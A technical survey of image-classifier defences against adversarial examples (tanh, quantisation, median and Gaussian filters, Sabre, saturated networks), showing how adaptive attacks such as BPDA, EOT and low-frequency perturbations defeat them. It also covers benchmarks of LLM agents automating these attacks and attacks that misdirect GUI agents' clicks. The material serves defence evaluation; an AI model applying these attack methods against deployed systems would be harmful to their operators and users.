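Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks on each picture and counting it as correct only if the classifier withstands all of them. This method would have prevented this result, because attacked accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy if one of the "attacks" leaves the picture unchanged.

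The systems that Rakin and colleagues recommended for photographs, which use tanh alone, pass the check. This means only that their figures are possible, and those figures come from the same attack that improved accuracy on the four systems above.

### Check two: turning the picture grey

The second check applies when the budget reaches 0.5. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker can turn every picture uniformly grey, which limits any classifier to about 11% accuracy on MNIST.

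At this budget, Rakin and colleagues report 95.52% accuracy with ordinary training and 97.88% with adversarial training. For more than 8,400 of the 10,000 digits, a grey square would have caused a misclassification where LS-PGA did not.

The grey picture also works if the defender keeps the stage secret, because the attacker needs no gradients, no access to the classifier and no information about g. Any fixed function g turns identical grey pictures into identical outputs. With batch normalisation, the output also depends on the rest of the batch, but a grey picture still contains no information about which digit it used to be. Hiding the stage therefore can't make these two figures valid measures of robust accuracy.

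The figures could be possible if the attack applied ε after batch normalisation, since the real budget would then have been too small to produce a grey picture. But they would then come from an easier test than the one reported. This explanation can't account for the 38.08% for thermometer encoding alone, because that system has no batch normalisation.

### What follows from the two checks

LS-PGA missed adversarial examples that were easy to construct in each case that fails a check, unless the budget was smaller than stated. Some of the reported figures are far too high to be useful as upper bounds on robust accuracy.

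The stages may still have an effect, because a failed attack leaves robust accuracy unknown, anywhere between zero and the upper bound. The checks also don't rule out the study's main MNIST result, 98.3% at ε = 0.3 without adversarial training. With that budget, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so the digit stays visible and a good classifier could still recognise it. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy at this budget under a much longer attack. But Rakin and colleagues' 98.3% is weak evidence, because it rests on seven steps of an attack that missed thousands of adversarial examples at ε = 0.5. Testing it properly would take an adaptive attack, such as BPDA with many more steps.

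### Sabre: the same errors six years later

The defence Sabre filters noise out of an input and reconstructs the input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Diallo and Patras presented Sabre in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. They reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at ε = 8/255.

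*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) showed that Sabre's results fail both checks. Sabre's reported accuracy was 92.66% at ε = 0.5. On a dataset of spoken commands, its reported accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. These errors are easy to spot. GPT-4 identified both when Carlini gave it a published evaluation checklist and images from the Sabre paper.

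Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre filters more strongly when there is more noise, so it can clean an attacked input more thoroughly than an unattacked one. This may explain why accuracy rose, but an attacker would then submit the unattacked input. They also said that the limit at ε = 0.5 is sound in theory but doesn't guarantee that any attack will find the perturbation. That is true of a particular attack such as PGD, which is why surviving PGD doesn't prove robustness.

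Carlini then attacked the code. Diallo and Patras changed it three times in response, and he broke each new version.

| Version of Sabre | Why the attack had failed | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The test code used BPDA on a stage that was already differentiable | Removed BPDA | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | A supposedly smooth rounding function had a slope that pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA | 100% attack success on CIFAR-10; 21% on MNIST with pixels rounded to 0 or 1 |
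| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Left out the rounding while computing the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

In the original version of Sabre, BPDA itself caused gradient masking, because it replaced a useful gradient with that of the identity function. In the second version, the real gradient was misleading and BPDA was the remedy. An adaptive attacker therefore has to examine how each stage works instead of applying BPDA to everything. Diallo and Patras had counted AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks, as adaptive, but its designers had not tailored it to Sabre.

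Two of the results are somewhat uncertain. Carlini trained the CIFAR-10 network for the second version himself, because Diallo and Patras had not yet released their network. Diallo and Patras did not confirm his adversarial examples for the fourth version, although he asked them several times.

The 21% result on MNIST is an exception to the general failure. When every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1, a black pixel that the attacker has raised to 0.3 goes back to 0, so the rounding removes most of the perturbation. Little of this can be credited to Sabre, since *Feature Squeezing* had already reported an attack success rate of only 13% for the same rounding alone. When Carlini rounded the pixels to tenths instead, his attack succeeded on every MNIST digit.

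### GateDrain: twelve settings against an adaptive attack

In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) compared attackers who ignore the pre-processing with attackers who take it into account. In the system they studied, a small network on a device classifies each picture and passes it to a larger network in the cloud if it isn't confident enough, meaning that the probabilities of the two most likely classes differ by less than 0.72. The attacker tries to overload the cloud service by making the small network pass on as many pictures as possible.

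Without an attack, 46.3% of 1,000 test pictures from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, went to the cloud. With 40 steps of PGD and ε = 8/255, the share rose to 99.9%. Gu and colleagues then put twelve pre-processing settings in front of the small network:

- JPEG compression at three quality levels
- reduction of the colour depth to 7, 6 or 5 bits
- random noise at three strengths
- a median filter over 3 by 3 pixels
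- random resizing and padding
- reduced colour depth followed by the median filter

Against attackers who ignored the pre-processing, the strongest JPEG setting did best, lowering the share of pictures sent to the cloud to 85.6%. Gu and colleagues then adapted the attack to each setting. They used BPDA with the identity function for JPEG, colour depth and the median filter, and EOT with eight random draws per step for noise and resizing. In all twelve cases, at least 99.8% of the pictures went to the cloud again. Even without an attack, the pre-processing lowered the small network's accuracy by up to 6.1 points and raised the share of pictures sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points.

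The attack in this experiment targeted the routing gate. The attacker only had to narrow the gap between the top two classes to below 0.72, which is easier than making a wrong class overtake the right one, so the 99.8% success rate is not a misclassification rate. Gu and colleagues also used a network that had not been trained on processed pictures, whereas Rakin and colleagues trained theirs on the output of their pipeline. The experiment still shows that a result against an unaware attacker is weak evidence of robustness to an adaptive one.

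### Automating the re-evaluation

Breaking a defence by hand takes expert time, so most published defences are never tested this way. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do the work. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code, but couldn't get most of them to run after a few hours' effort. Their benchmark contains 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

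Their agent, a language model that can write and run code, had to complete four tasks: run the defended classifier, make it differentiable, carry out FGSM, and extend this to PGD. It broke a defence if it reduced accuracy to less than half of the original value. The best model on the 51 real implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, progressed as follows:

| Task | Implementations completed, out of 51 |
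|---|---|
| Run the classifier | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| FGSM | 13 |
| PGD, with accuracy more than halved | 11 |

The agent mostly failed at the second task because a defence contained a step with no obvious smooth replacement. In other cases it had a gradient that didn't lead to adversarial examples, and it never worked out how to repair an obfuscated gradient.

The 40 implementations that the agent didn't break are not necessarily robust. Sixteen implementations were written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated software library, and none of the models that Carlini and colleagues tried broke any of them, because the models kept calling functions that the library doesn't have. The 11 successes don't prove that those defences are weak either, since the researchers may have used simplified versions or poor settings. A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a group of agents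 together broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. These agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so agents using current models may do considerably better.

Research on language models has reached similar conclusions about testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that without capable testing tools, developers risk deploying defences that only appear robust. *Claudini* (2026) proposes that any defence should, at a minimum, be tested against automated attacks.

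### Papers that still assume an unaware attacker

Some researchers still test pre-processing only against attackers who don't know about it. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tests six kinds of pre-processing, including blurring, median filtering and reduced colour depth, on three networks. The attacker knew the network but not the defence, and used only FGSM.

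Even this weak attack defeated most of the defences. ResNet50 with colour depth reduced to 4 bits did best, correctly classifying 52.23% of the attacked pictures, all of which it had classified correctly before the attack. That result used an attack budget of 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, about one sixtieth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. On EfficientNetB0, a compact network for small devices, no defence recovered more than 0.6% of the pictures at any budget. Mukta and colleagues acknowledge that all their success rates are upper bounds and that an adaptive or iterative attacker would lower them.

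## Does a saturating function such as tanh help?

Tanh weakens a perturbation only where its curve flattens, so whether it protects an image depends on where the pixel values fall on the curve.

### Pixels from 0 to 1

The slope of tanh at x is 1 − tanh²(x), which is 1 for a black pixel (x = 0), 0.79 for mid-grey and 0.42 for white (x = 1). Tanh therefore preserves the size of a small change to a black pixel but shrinks a small change to a white pixel by a little over half. The curve becomes nearly flat only beyond about x = 2, where the slope is 0.07, and the maximum pixel value is 1.

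Tanh also reduces the image's contrast, lowering white from 1 to 0.76, so the size of the perturbation matters relative to the contrast that remains. Suppose an attacker tries to wash out a white digit on a black background by brightening the background and darkening the stroke by the full ε = 0.3.

| | Before tanh | After tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Clean background and stroke | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.76 |
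| Attacked background and stroke | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.29 and 0.60 |
| Clean contrast | 1 | 0.76 |
| Attacked contrast | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Share of contrast left | 40% | 41% |

Tanh preserves one more percentage point of contrast. It reduces the change to the stroke from 30% of the full range to 21%, but increases the change to the background from 30% to 38%, and most of a digit picture is background. In photographs too, tanh increases the perturbation relative to the range for any pixel darker than about 0.53.

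*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) uses "saturation" for a different operation, which pushes pixels towards 0 or 1 to make new versions of a dataset.

### Pixels from 0 to 255

Rakin and colleagues do not state what scale their pixels were on when they applied tanh. Their budgets suit a scale from 0 to 1, but they also describe MNIST's pixels as 8-bit values, which run from 0 to 255 unless rescaled.

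On the larger scale, tanh acts as a threshold just above black. It maps a pixel value of 0 to 0, 1 to 0.76, 3 to 0.995, and anything higher to practically 1. Raising a black pixel by 3 levels out of 255 turns it almost white, and with a budget of 0.3 the attacker can raise it by 76. The attacker can raise the whole background past the threshold and leave the stroke alone, so that the classifier receives a uniformly white square. As with uniformly grey digits, robust accuracy could then be no more than about 11%, far below the 69.55% and 94.42% reported for tanh.

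This version of tanh would also damage the attacker's gradients. At a pixel value of 10 the slope is about eight billionths, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero if the slope is computed as 1 − tanh²(x). An attack such as PGD would then get no information about any pixel that isn't almost black.

The larger scale is unlikely, at least for CIFAR-10. Few pixels in a photograph are that close to black, so the threshold would turn most pictures nearly blank. Yet the CIFAR-10 network with tanh had a clean accuracy of 90.36%, almost the same as with thermometer encoding alone.

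### A classifier can undo tanh

When pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, tanh gives each value a different output, so its inverse, artanh(z) = ½ ln((1 + z)/(1 − z)), recovers the original value.

Applying tanh to the input does not change the best robust accuracy that anyone could reach, provided the classifier is flexible enough to represent the inverse of tanh. For any classifier h of unprocessed images, the classifier f(z) = h(artanh(z)) gives f(tanh(x)) = h(x) for every image x, attacked or not, so the same perturbations fool both systems. Conversely, tanh followed by any classifier is itself a classifier of the original images. Tanh curves only gently between 0 and 1, so a network should have little trouble approximating the inverse.

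If tanh does improve a result, the improvement has to come from somewhere else:

- **Training.** Networks that could in principle compute the same thing may learn different weights when their inputs are scaled differently.
- **Later rounding.** Equal steps after tanh correspond to unequal steps in the original pixels, so tanh changes what a quantiser throws away.
- **Weaker gradients.** The attack may get worse while the adversarial examples stay where they are.

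If pixels run from 0 to 1, weaker gradients are unlikely to explain any benefit from tanh against FGSM and PGD. By the chain rule, the gradient at each pixel is the gradient at the output of tanh multiplied by the slope of tanh at that pixel's value. This slope lies between 0.42 and 1, so it can't change the gradient's sign, and these attacks use only the sign. LS-PGA, the attack that Rakin and colleagues used, works differently, so this argument does not settle whether weaker gradients matter there.

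Sigmoid and tanh are both invertible, so neither destroys information. Yet without adversarial training, sigmoid scored 0% on MNIST and tanh scored 69.55%. The gap must come from training, rounding or the attack, but the study can't separate these causes because every variant with tanh or sigmoid also included the quantiser.

### Networks trained to saturate

Tanh hardly saturates on pixel values between 0 and 1, so results from it are weak evidence about whether saturation works as a defence. A better test would use a network whose internal units operate on the flat parts of their activation functions.

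Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) built such networks in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. Like Rakin and colleagues, they started from the linearity argument. They noted that the branches of a nerve cell behave like switches, so at most ten to a few hundred inputs can add up linearly. To imitate this, they added a penalty to the training loss that grows with each unit's distance from the nearest flat part of its curve. For a sigmoid unit with output s, the penalty is s(1 − s), which is close to zero only when the output is near 0 or 1. They gradually increased the penalty's weight during training.

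They tested three kinds of network on MNIST, using FGSM with ε = 0.25. ReLU, the activation function in two of them, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

| Training | Sigmoid network, clean / attacked | ReLU network, clean / attacked | Convolutional network, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% / 0% | 98.1% / 0.41% | 99.35% / 5.62% |
| On FGSM examples | 92.27% / 81.71% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 99.32% / 83.83% |
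| With saturation penalty | 97.01% / 94.43% | 95.24% / 94.59% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

The saturated networks beat the ones trained on FGSM examples, even though their own training included no adversarial examples. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks that targeted a particular wrong class. One ran for 30 million steps without making the network classify a 3 as a 7. Another used L-BFGS, a method that also estimates the curvature of the loss, and failed in most cases after 1,000 steps.

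Those failures are suspicious because the iterative attacks, as described, put no limit on the perturbation, so they could have replaced the 3 with a picture of a 7. The failure of an attack with no such limit is one of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs.

Nayebi and Ganguli thought the flatness was a strength because a gradient attack would struggle to cross it. When they moved in a straight line from a picture of one digit to a picture of another, an ordinary network's output changed smoothly, whereas a saturated network's output stayed almost constant and then jumped. The flatness may make the jump harder to find, but an adversarial example still exists if the jump lies within the allowed perturbation.

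Their other explanation is that the saturated networks had a few very large weights and many near zero, which would make them harder to attack even if nothing were hidden. Four weights of 0.5 have the same sum of squares as a single weight of 1 with three zeros, but their absolute values add up to 2 rather than 1. An attacker who can change each input by a fixed amount can therefore shift the second weighted sum only half as far. In simulations of a linear classifier, weights drawn from a distribution of this shape increased the perturbation needed by almost 40%, and weights drawn from the trained networks increased it by up to 300%.

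### The gradients had become zero

Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients that FGSM used. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient values were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every gradient value was zero, so FGSM left the image unchanged. It succeeded on 62% of the remaining images.

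The zeros come from rounding. If a sigmoid unit receives an input of 40, its output s differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small a difference to represent even in 64-bit arithmetic. The computer therefore stores s as exactly 1 and calculates the slope, s(1 − s), as exactly 0.

Brendel and Bethge avoided this by reducing the gain of the sigmoids (multiplying their inputs by a small number) while computing the gradient. With a gain of 0.1, the input of 40 becomes 4, the output is 0.98, and the slope is a usable 0.018. They then gave the resulting picture to the original network at full gain. The ReLU network saturated in the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, so they scaled down the scores instead.

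| Saturated network | Clean | Plain FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

One step of a weak attack succeeded once the gradient was usable. The rebuilt networks had a similar distribution of large, sparse weights to the originals, but these weights did not prevent the attack.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not rule out important differences between their networks and Nayebi and Ganguli's. They also did not report results for the convolutional network, which had the best figures. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical artefact.

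### Capping the activations

Saturation can still leave gradients usable. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017, *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*) replaced ReLU with a bounded ReLU, which sets negative values to 0, leaves values between 0 and t unchanged, and caps larger values at t. They used t = 1 and intended the cap to stop a small perturbation from growing as it passes through the layers.

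They supported the idea with a bound showing that no output of a capped layer can change by more than t, however the input changes. The bound is correct but weak. An output can still go from 0 to t, which is enough to change the predicted class, and the bound is no tighter for small perturbations than for large ones.

On MNIST under white-box FGSM with ε = 0.1, the cap raised the accuracy of a simple convolutional network from 73.88% to 87.74%, but lowered that of a residual network from 61.88% to 58.51%. Zantedeschi and colleagues then combined the cap with Gaussian noise, training the simple network on ten noisy copies of each picture. They gradually increased the FGSM perturbation until the prediction changed. The average perturbation needed was 0.202 on their scale for the undefended network and 0.471 for the combination, which they argued was large enough for a person to notice. Noise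 alone did nearly as well, at 0.440.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its description and ran their own iterative attack on it unmodified. The attack looks for the picture nearest to the original that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class. It succeeded every time, though the defence changed the distance between the two pictures, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

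| Network | MNIST, mean distance | CIFAR-10, mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The cap by itself increased the distance by about 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10, and adding it to the noise made MNIST slightly easier to attack. This attack has no distance limit, so a 100% success rate does not mean that robust accuracy is zero at every budget. Still, the small increases show that the cap contributed very little. Most of the benefit came from the noise, and Carlini and Wagner noted that adversarial training increases the distance by much more.

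### Tanh inside the network and at its output

Within months of the pre-processing study, Rakin, Gong and Fan moved tanh into the network. They and Yi proposed rounding the outputs of the internal units to a few levels in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2018). *Defensive Quantization* (2019) re-tested the tanh version on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and 2-bit rounding. It compared this version with a network that had the same rounding but used ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6, instead of tanh. The black-box attacker computed PGD examples on a separately trained network.

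| Adversarially trained network | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| Tanh and rounding | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| ReLU6 and rounding | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

Tanh adds 20 points to accuracy under the white-box attack, but that attack must be missing adversarial examples, because the weaker black-box attack lowers the tanh network's accuracy further. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 61.57%. The ReLU6 network has the same rounding but shows neither the gain nor the greater damage from the black-box attack, which suggests that tanh causes both. This result applies only partly to tanh as a pre-processing stage, because values inside a network can go far beyond 1, where tanh is much flatter than it is over the range of pixel values.

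In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) put the saturating function at the output end of the network, between the class scores and the softmax. During training they divided the scores by a "temperature" of 20 for MNIST or 50 for CIFAR-10 before applying tanh or sigmoid, and at prediction time they omitted the division. With the MNIST temperature, a score of 40 would enter tanh as 2 during training, where the slope is 0.07, but as 40 at prediction time, where the slope is about 10⁻³⁴. The gradient that reaches the image is multiplied by that slope.

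On CIFAR-10 with ε = 6/255, an iterative version of FGSM fooled the ordinary network on 96.75% of the images it had classified correctly, and the tanh network on 1.14%. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 100% to 1.75%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.95% to 80.15%. Tuna and colleagues acknowledge that the method works by masking gradients but still describe the result as robustness.

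Their CIFAR-10 results for tanh show two warning signs. Single-step FGSM succeeded more often than the iterative version (1.7% against 1.14%), and doubling the perturbation budget from 3/255 to 6/255 raised the iterative attack's success rate by only 0.19 percentage points.

Because tanh is an increasing function, the class with the highest score before a final tanh also has the highest score after it, unless rounding makes two scores equal. Removing the layer after training therefore changes neither the predictions nor the adversarial examples. Any real robustness would have to come from the learned weights. An attacker can delete the final tanh, compute the perturbation on the remaining network, and submit the perturbed image to the full system.

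A similar attack had already worked against defensive distillation, an earlier defence that also trained with a high temperature and dropped it afterwards. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) explains that attackers bypassed its saturated softmax by using the raw scores. Tuna and colleagues did not report an attack on the scores before tanh. They mention Square Attack, which uses no gradients and can break defences that mask them, but all six attacks they ran rely on gradients.

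## Does smoothing the image help?

Tanh acts on each pixel by itself, while a smoothing filter combines each pixel with its neighbours. Its effect on a perturbation therefore depends on the pattern of the changes as well as their size. The filter mostly cancels out fine patterns but leaves broad ones almost unchanged.

### Three filters on one patch

Suppose the 3 by 3 window around a pixel has a bright edge on its right:

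| Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

- A mean filter adds the nine values and divides by nine, so the centre pixel changes from 0.3 to 0.4.
- A median filter sorts the values and takes the fifth, which is 0.2.
- A maximum filter takes the largest, 0.9.

With all three filters, if no pixel in the window changes by more than ε, the output cannot change by more than ε. The filters differ in which changes they remove. The next table shows how much the output changes for a flat grey window, where every pixel starts at 0.5 and ε is 0.09.

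| Change to the nine pixels | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel raised | +0.01 | 0 | +0.09 |
| One pixel lowered | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard: five raised, four lowered | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| All nine raised | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| All nine lowered | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The 3×3 mean filter shrinks the checkerboard perturbation from ε to ε/9, because the four lowered pixels cancel four of the five raised ones. If all nine changes have the same sign, nothing cancels and the filter doesn't shrink the perturbation.

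In a flat window, the median filter removes any change that affects fewer than five of the nine pixels, so it is good at removing isolated specks. It has no effect on the checkerboard, because five of the nine pixels in every window have the same value as the centre pixel, so the median is that value.

The maximum filter makes it easier for an attacker to brighten an image than to darken it. A single brightened pixel is the maximum of all nine windows that contain it, so it becomes a block of nine bright pixels. The attacker has to lower all nine pixels in a window to darken a flat area. The filter also turns a checkerboard perturbation into uniform brightening, which may partly explain why accuracy under attack fell to 0 when Rakin and colleagues added the filter to tanh.

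All three filters also remove or distort detail that the classifier may need. On a black background, the mean filter turns a white line one pixel wide into a dark grey band, the median filter erases it and the maximum filter triples its width.

### Fine and coarse patterns

Spatial frequency measures how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. A checkerboard has the highest frequency that a grid of pixels can hold, while a gradual change from dark to light across the whole picture has a very low one. Any perturbation is a sum of patterns with different frequencies, and a mean filter multiplies each of them by its own factor. For smooth stripes that repeat every p pixels, the factor for a 3 by 3 filter is

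(1 + 2 cos(2π/p)) / 3

because each output averages one column of the wave with the columns on either side.

| Stripes repeat every | Share of the perturbation left |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 33% |
| 3 pixels | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 33% |
| 8 pixels | 80% |
| 16 pixels | 95% |
| 32 pixels | 99% |

At two pixels the factor is −1/3, so light and dark stripes also swap places. A checkerboard alternates in both directions, so the factor applies twice, giving 1/9.

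An attacker can therefore avoid most of the filter's effect by using broader patterns. Even a CIFAR-10 picture, only 32 pixels wide, fits four repeats of an eight-pixel stripe. The median and maximum filters also pass broad changes, although they are not weighted sums and so have no fixed factor for each frequency.

A white-box attacker doesn't have to choose these patterns by hand. Backpropagating through the mean filter sets the gradient at each input pixel to the average of the gradients at the nine outputs that the pixel affects. This blurs the gradient and steers PGD towards coarser perturbations. The filter is differentiable, so the attacker doesn't need BPDA.

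### Attackers who do not know about the filter

Smoothing has shown its strongest results against attackers who do not take it into account. *Feature Squeezing* tested a 2-by-2-pixel median filter in front of ordinary networks, without retraining them. Four pixels have two middle values, and the filter took the larger one. For each dataset, the attackers altered 100 pictures that the network had classified correctly.

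| Accuracy without filter → with filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 99.43% → 99.28% | 94.84% → 89.29% | 69.70% → 65.40% |
| FGSM | 54% → 61% | 15% → 38% | 1% → 22% |
| Iterative FGSM | 9% → 16% | 8% → 56% | 0% → 28% |
| Carlini and Wagner, smallest overall change | 0% → 51% | 0% → 87% | 10% → 81% |
| Carlini and Wagner, fewest pixels changed | 0% → 39% | 0% → 88% | 0% → 85% |
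| Average over all attacks tested | 13.00% → 48.10% | 2.27% → 77.27% | 2.78% → 68.11% |

The averages overstate the filter's benefit because they include several attacks that make large changes to a few pixels, which a median filter removes best. Iterative FGSM is closer to the threat in the rest of this report because it limits every pixel's change, as PGD does. Against it, the filter added only 7 points on MNIST. The 56% on CIFAR-10 comes from a perturbation budget of about 0.008, a quarter of the usual one.

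Enlarging the window to 3 by 3 pixels raised average attacked accuracy on MNIST to 55.30%. On ImageNet, it lowered average attacked accuracy slightly, to 67.22%, and reduced clean accuracy by another 3.3 points. Non-local smoothing, which averages similar patches from a wider area, kept clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 91.18%, but average attacked accuracy was only 53.00%.

*Feature Squeezing* uses smoothing as part of a detector, which classifies both the original and the filtered picture and rejects the picture if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much. The threshold is set to reject at most about 5% of clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the 2 by 2 median filter detected 83.6% of all successful adversarial examples, but only 55% of those from iterative FGSM and 18.8% of those from FGSM. The full detector also compares other versions of the picture, such as one with fewer colours. *Bypassing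 Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger attack settings readily get past the full detector with minimal visible distortion.

### Gaussian blur in 2026

Recent measurements of Gaussian blur show a similar benefit against attackers who don't know about the defence. Gaussian blur is a mean filter that gives nearer pixels more weight, and its parameter σ sets how far the blur spreads. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked two models that take a screenshot and output the coordinates of the place to click. They ran the attacks for 100 steps with ε = 16/255, then blurred the finished adversarial screenshots with σ = 1 and a 3×3-pixel window.

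| Without blur → with blur | OS-Atlas | UGround |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean screenshots | 84.20% → 80.82% | 88.29% → 87.66% |
| Attack moves the click off the right element | 75.07% → 20.92% | 72.93% → 13.09% |
| Attack moves the click to a chosen element | 44.86% → 3.12% | 62.67% → 2.25% |

The blur lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points on one model and 0.6 on the other. Some of the remaining misplaced clicks may come from the blur, since it also causes errors on clean screenshots. The blur leaves less than 1% of a checkerboard but about 84% of a stripe that repeats every eight pixels, so the attack probably relied on fine detail.

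Ran and Zhao did not test an attacker who optimises the perturbation through the blur, and they warn that their results do not establish robustness against one. Gu and colleagues tested such an attacker against a 3 by 3 median filter, and the filter no longer gave any protection.

Blur helped much less in the tests by Mukta and colleagues, although their perturbations were far smaller. The table shows the share of attacked images that each filter restored to the correct class at their smallest perturbation budget.

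| Filter | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 29.09% | 17.62% | 0.40% |
| Median, 5 by 5 | 22.08% | 13.22% | 0% |

Clean accuracy also dropped much more. Mukta and colleagues measured it only on EfficientNetB0, using 500 pictures that the network had classified correctly without a filter. Accuracy fell to 91.8% with σ = 0.5, 74.0% with σ = 1 and 63.2% with σ = 2. The median filter reduced it to 79.4% with a 3 by 3 window and 55.2% with a 5 by 5 window. The results for this network need some caution because its internal rescaling of the input distorted the image-quality measurements, which Mukta and colleagues excluded.

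The type of attack may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Ran and Zhao's attack adjusted each perturbation over 100 steps, while Mukta and colleagues used single-step FGSM. A perturbation tuned closely to one network may be easier to disrupt than a cruder one. The CIFAR-10 results in *Feature Squeezing* fit this idea. The filter restored 87% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's optimised attack but only 38% under FGSM, although FGSM also had twice the perturbation budget of its iterative version. If so, a filter can look most effective against an attack that is strong on the undefended network.

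### Attacks that use coarse patterns

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested what happens when attackers avoid fine detail. They used the four best defences from a 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each of these put a pre-processing stage in front of several classifiers. Sharma and colleagues placed each stage in front of the same adversarially trained ImageNet network:

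- a trained denoiser
- random resizing and padding
- a set of shifts, rotations and similar transformations
- median smoothing

The attack was an iterative version of FGSM with momentum, so each step also followed the direction of earlier steps. To control the pattern, Sharma and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a perturbation as a sum of waves. They set the unwanted waves to zero and converted the rest back into pixel changes. The images were 299 by 299 pixels, so keeping the lowest 128 by 128 frequencies left about 18% of the components.

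In one test, the attackers computed the perturbation on the network without its pre-processing stage, then submitted the perturbed image to the full system. Averaged over the four defences, coarse perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones. Against the denoiser that had won the competition, they succeeded as often as with no denoiser. When the attackers computed the perturbation on other networks, all four stages, including median smoothing, added almost no protection against coarse patterns. The attackers got these results by changing the pattern, without adapting their gradients to the filter.

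A smaller search space might also have made the attack more efficient, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies. The low frequencies always worked best. Smoothing the perturbation with a Gaussian filter gave similar results to the DCT, so an attacker can defeat these defences with much the same smoothing that a defender might use.

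Coarse perturbations do not always work better than unrestricted ones. They did worse against an ordinary ImageNet network, because the restriction removed fine patterns that would also have worked. They also did worse against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. The attack succeeded on 54.6% of pictures without a restriction, 46.4% when limited to the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies and 26.5% when limited to the lowest 4 by 4. Sharma and colleagues attribute this drop to the small size of CIFAR-10 pictures, which leaves little variety in frequency. However, that network had no smoothing filter, so the result does not show that smoothing would protect small pictures from coarse attacks.

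Coarse perturbations are also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found them noticeable at ε = 16/255, although people could still recognise the pictures. The l-infinity budget doesn't distinguish between fine and coarse patterns with the same maximum pixel change. Smoothing could therefore be more useful than its robust accuracy under that budget suggests if a defender cares only about changes people wouldn't notice.

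### Filtering the first layer instead of the picture

*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) moved the filter inside the network. The first layer of an image network produces several feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where particular local patterns occur. The study used an attack that puts black and white stickers on stop signs, changing a limited area by more than the usual limit on each pixel allows. Raju and Lipasti found no clear trace of the stickers in the image's frequencies, but saw sharp spikes in the feature maps.

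The test applied stickers computed on an undefended network to networks with a fixed blur. It used 40 pictures of stop signs, so each picture accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Blur | Accuracy on clean signs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| Picture, 3 by 3 | 100% | 87.5% |
| Picture, 5 by 5 | 100% | 67.5% |
| Feature maps, 3 by 3 | 100% | 65% |
| Feature maps, 5 by 5 | 87.5% | 17.5% |

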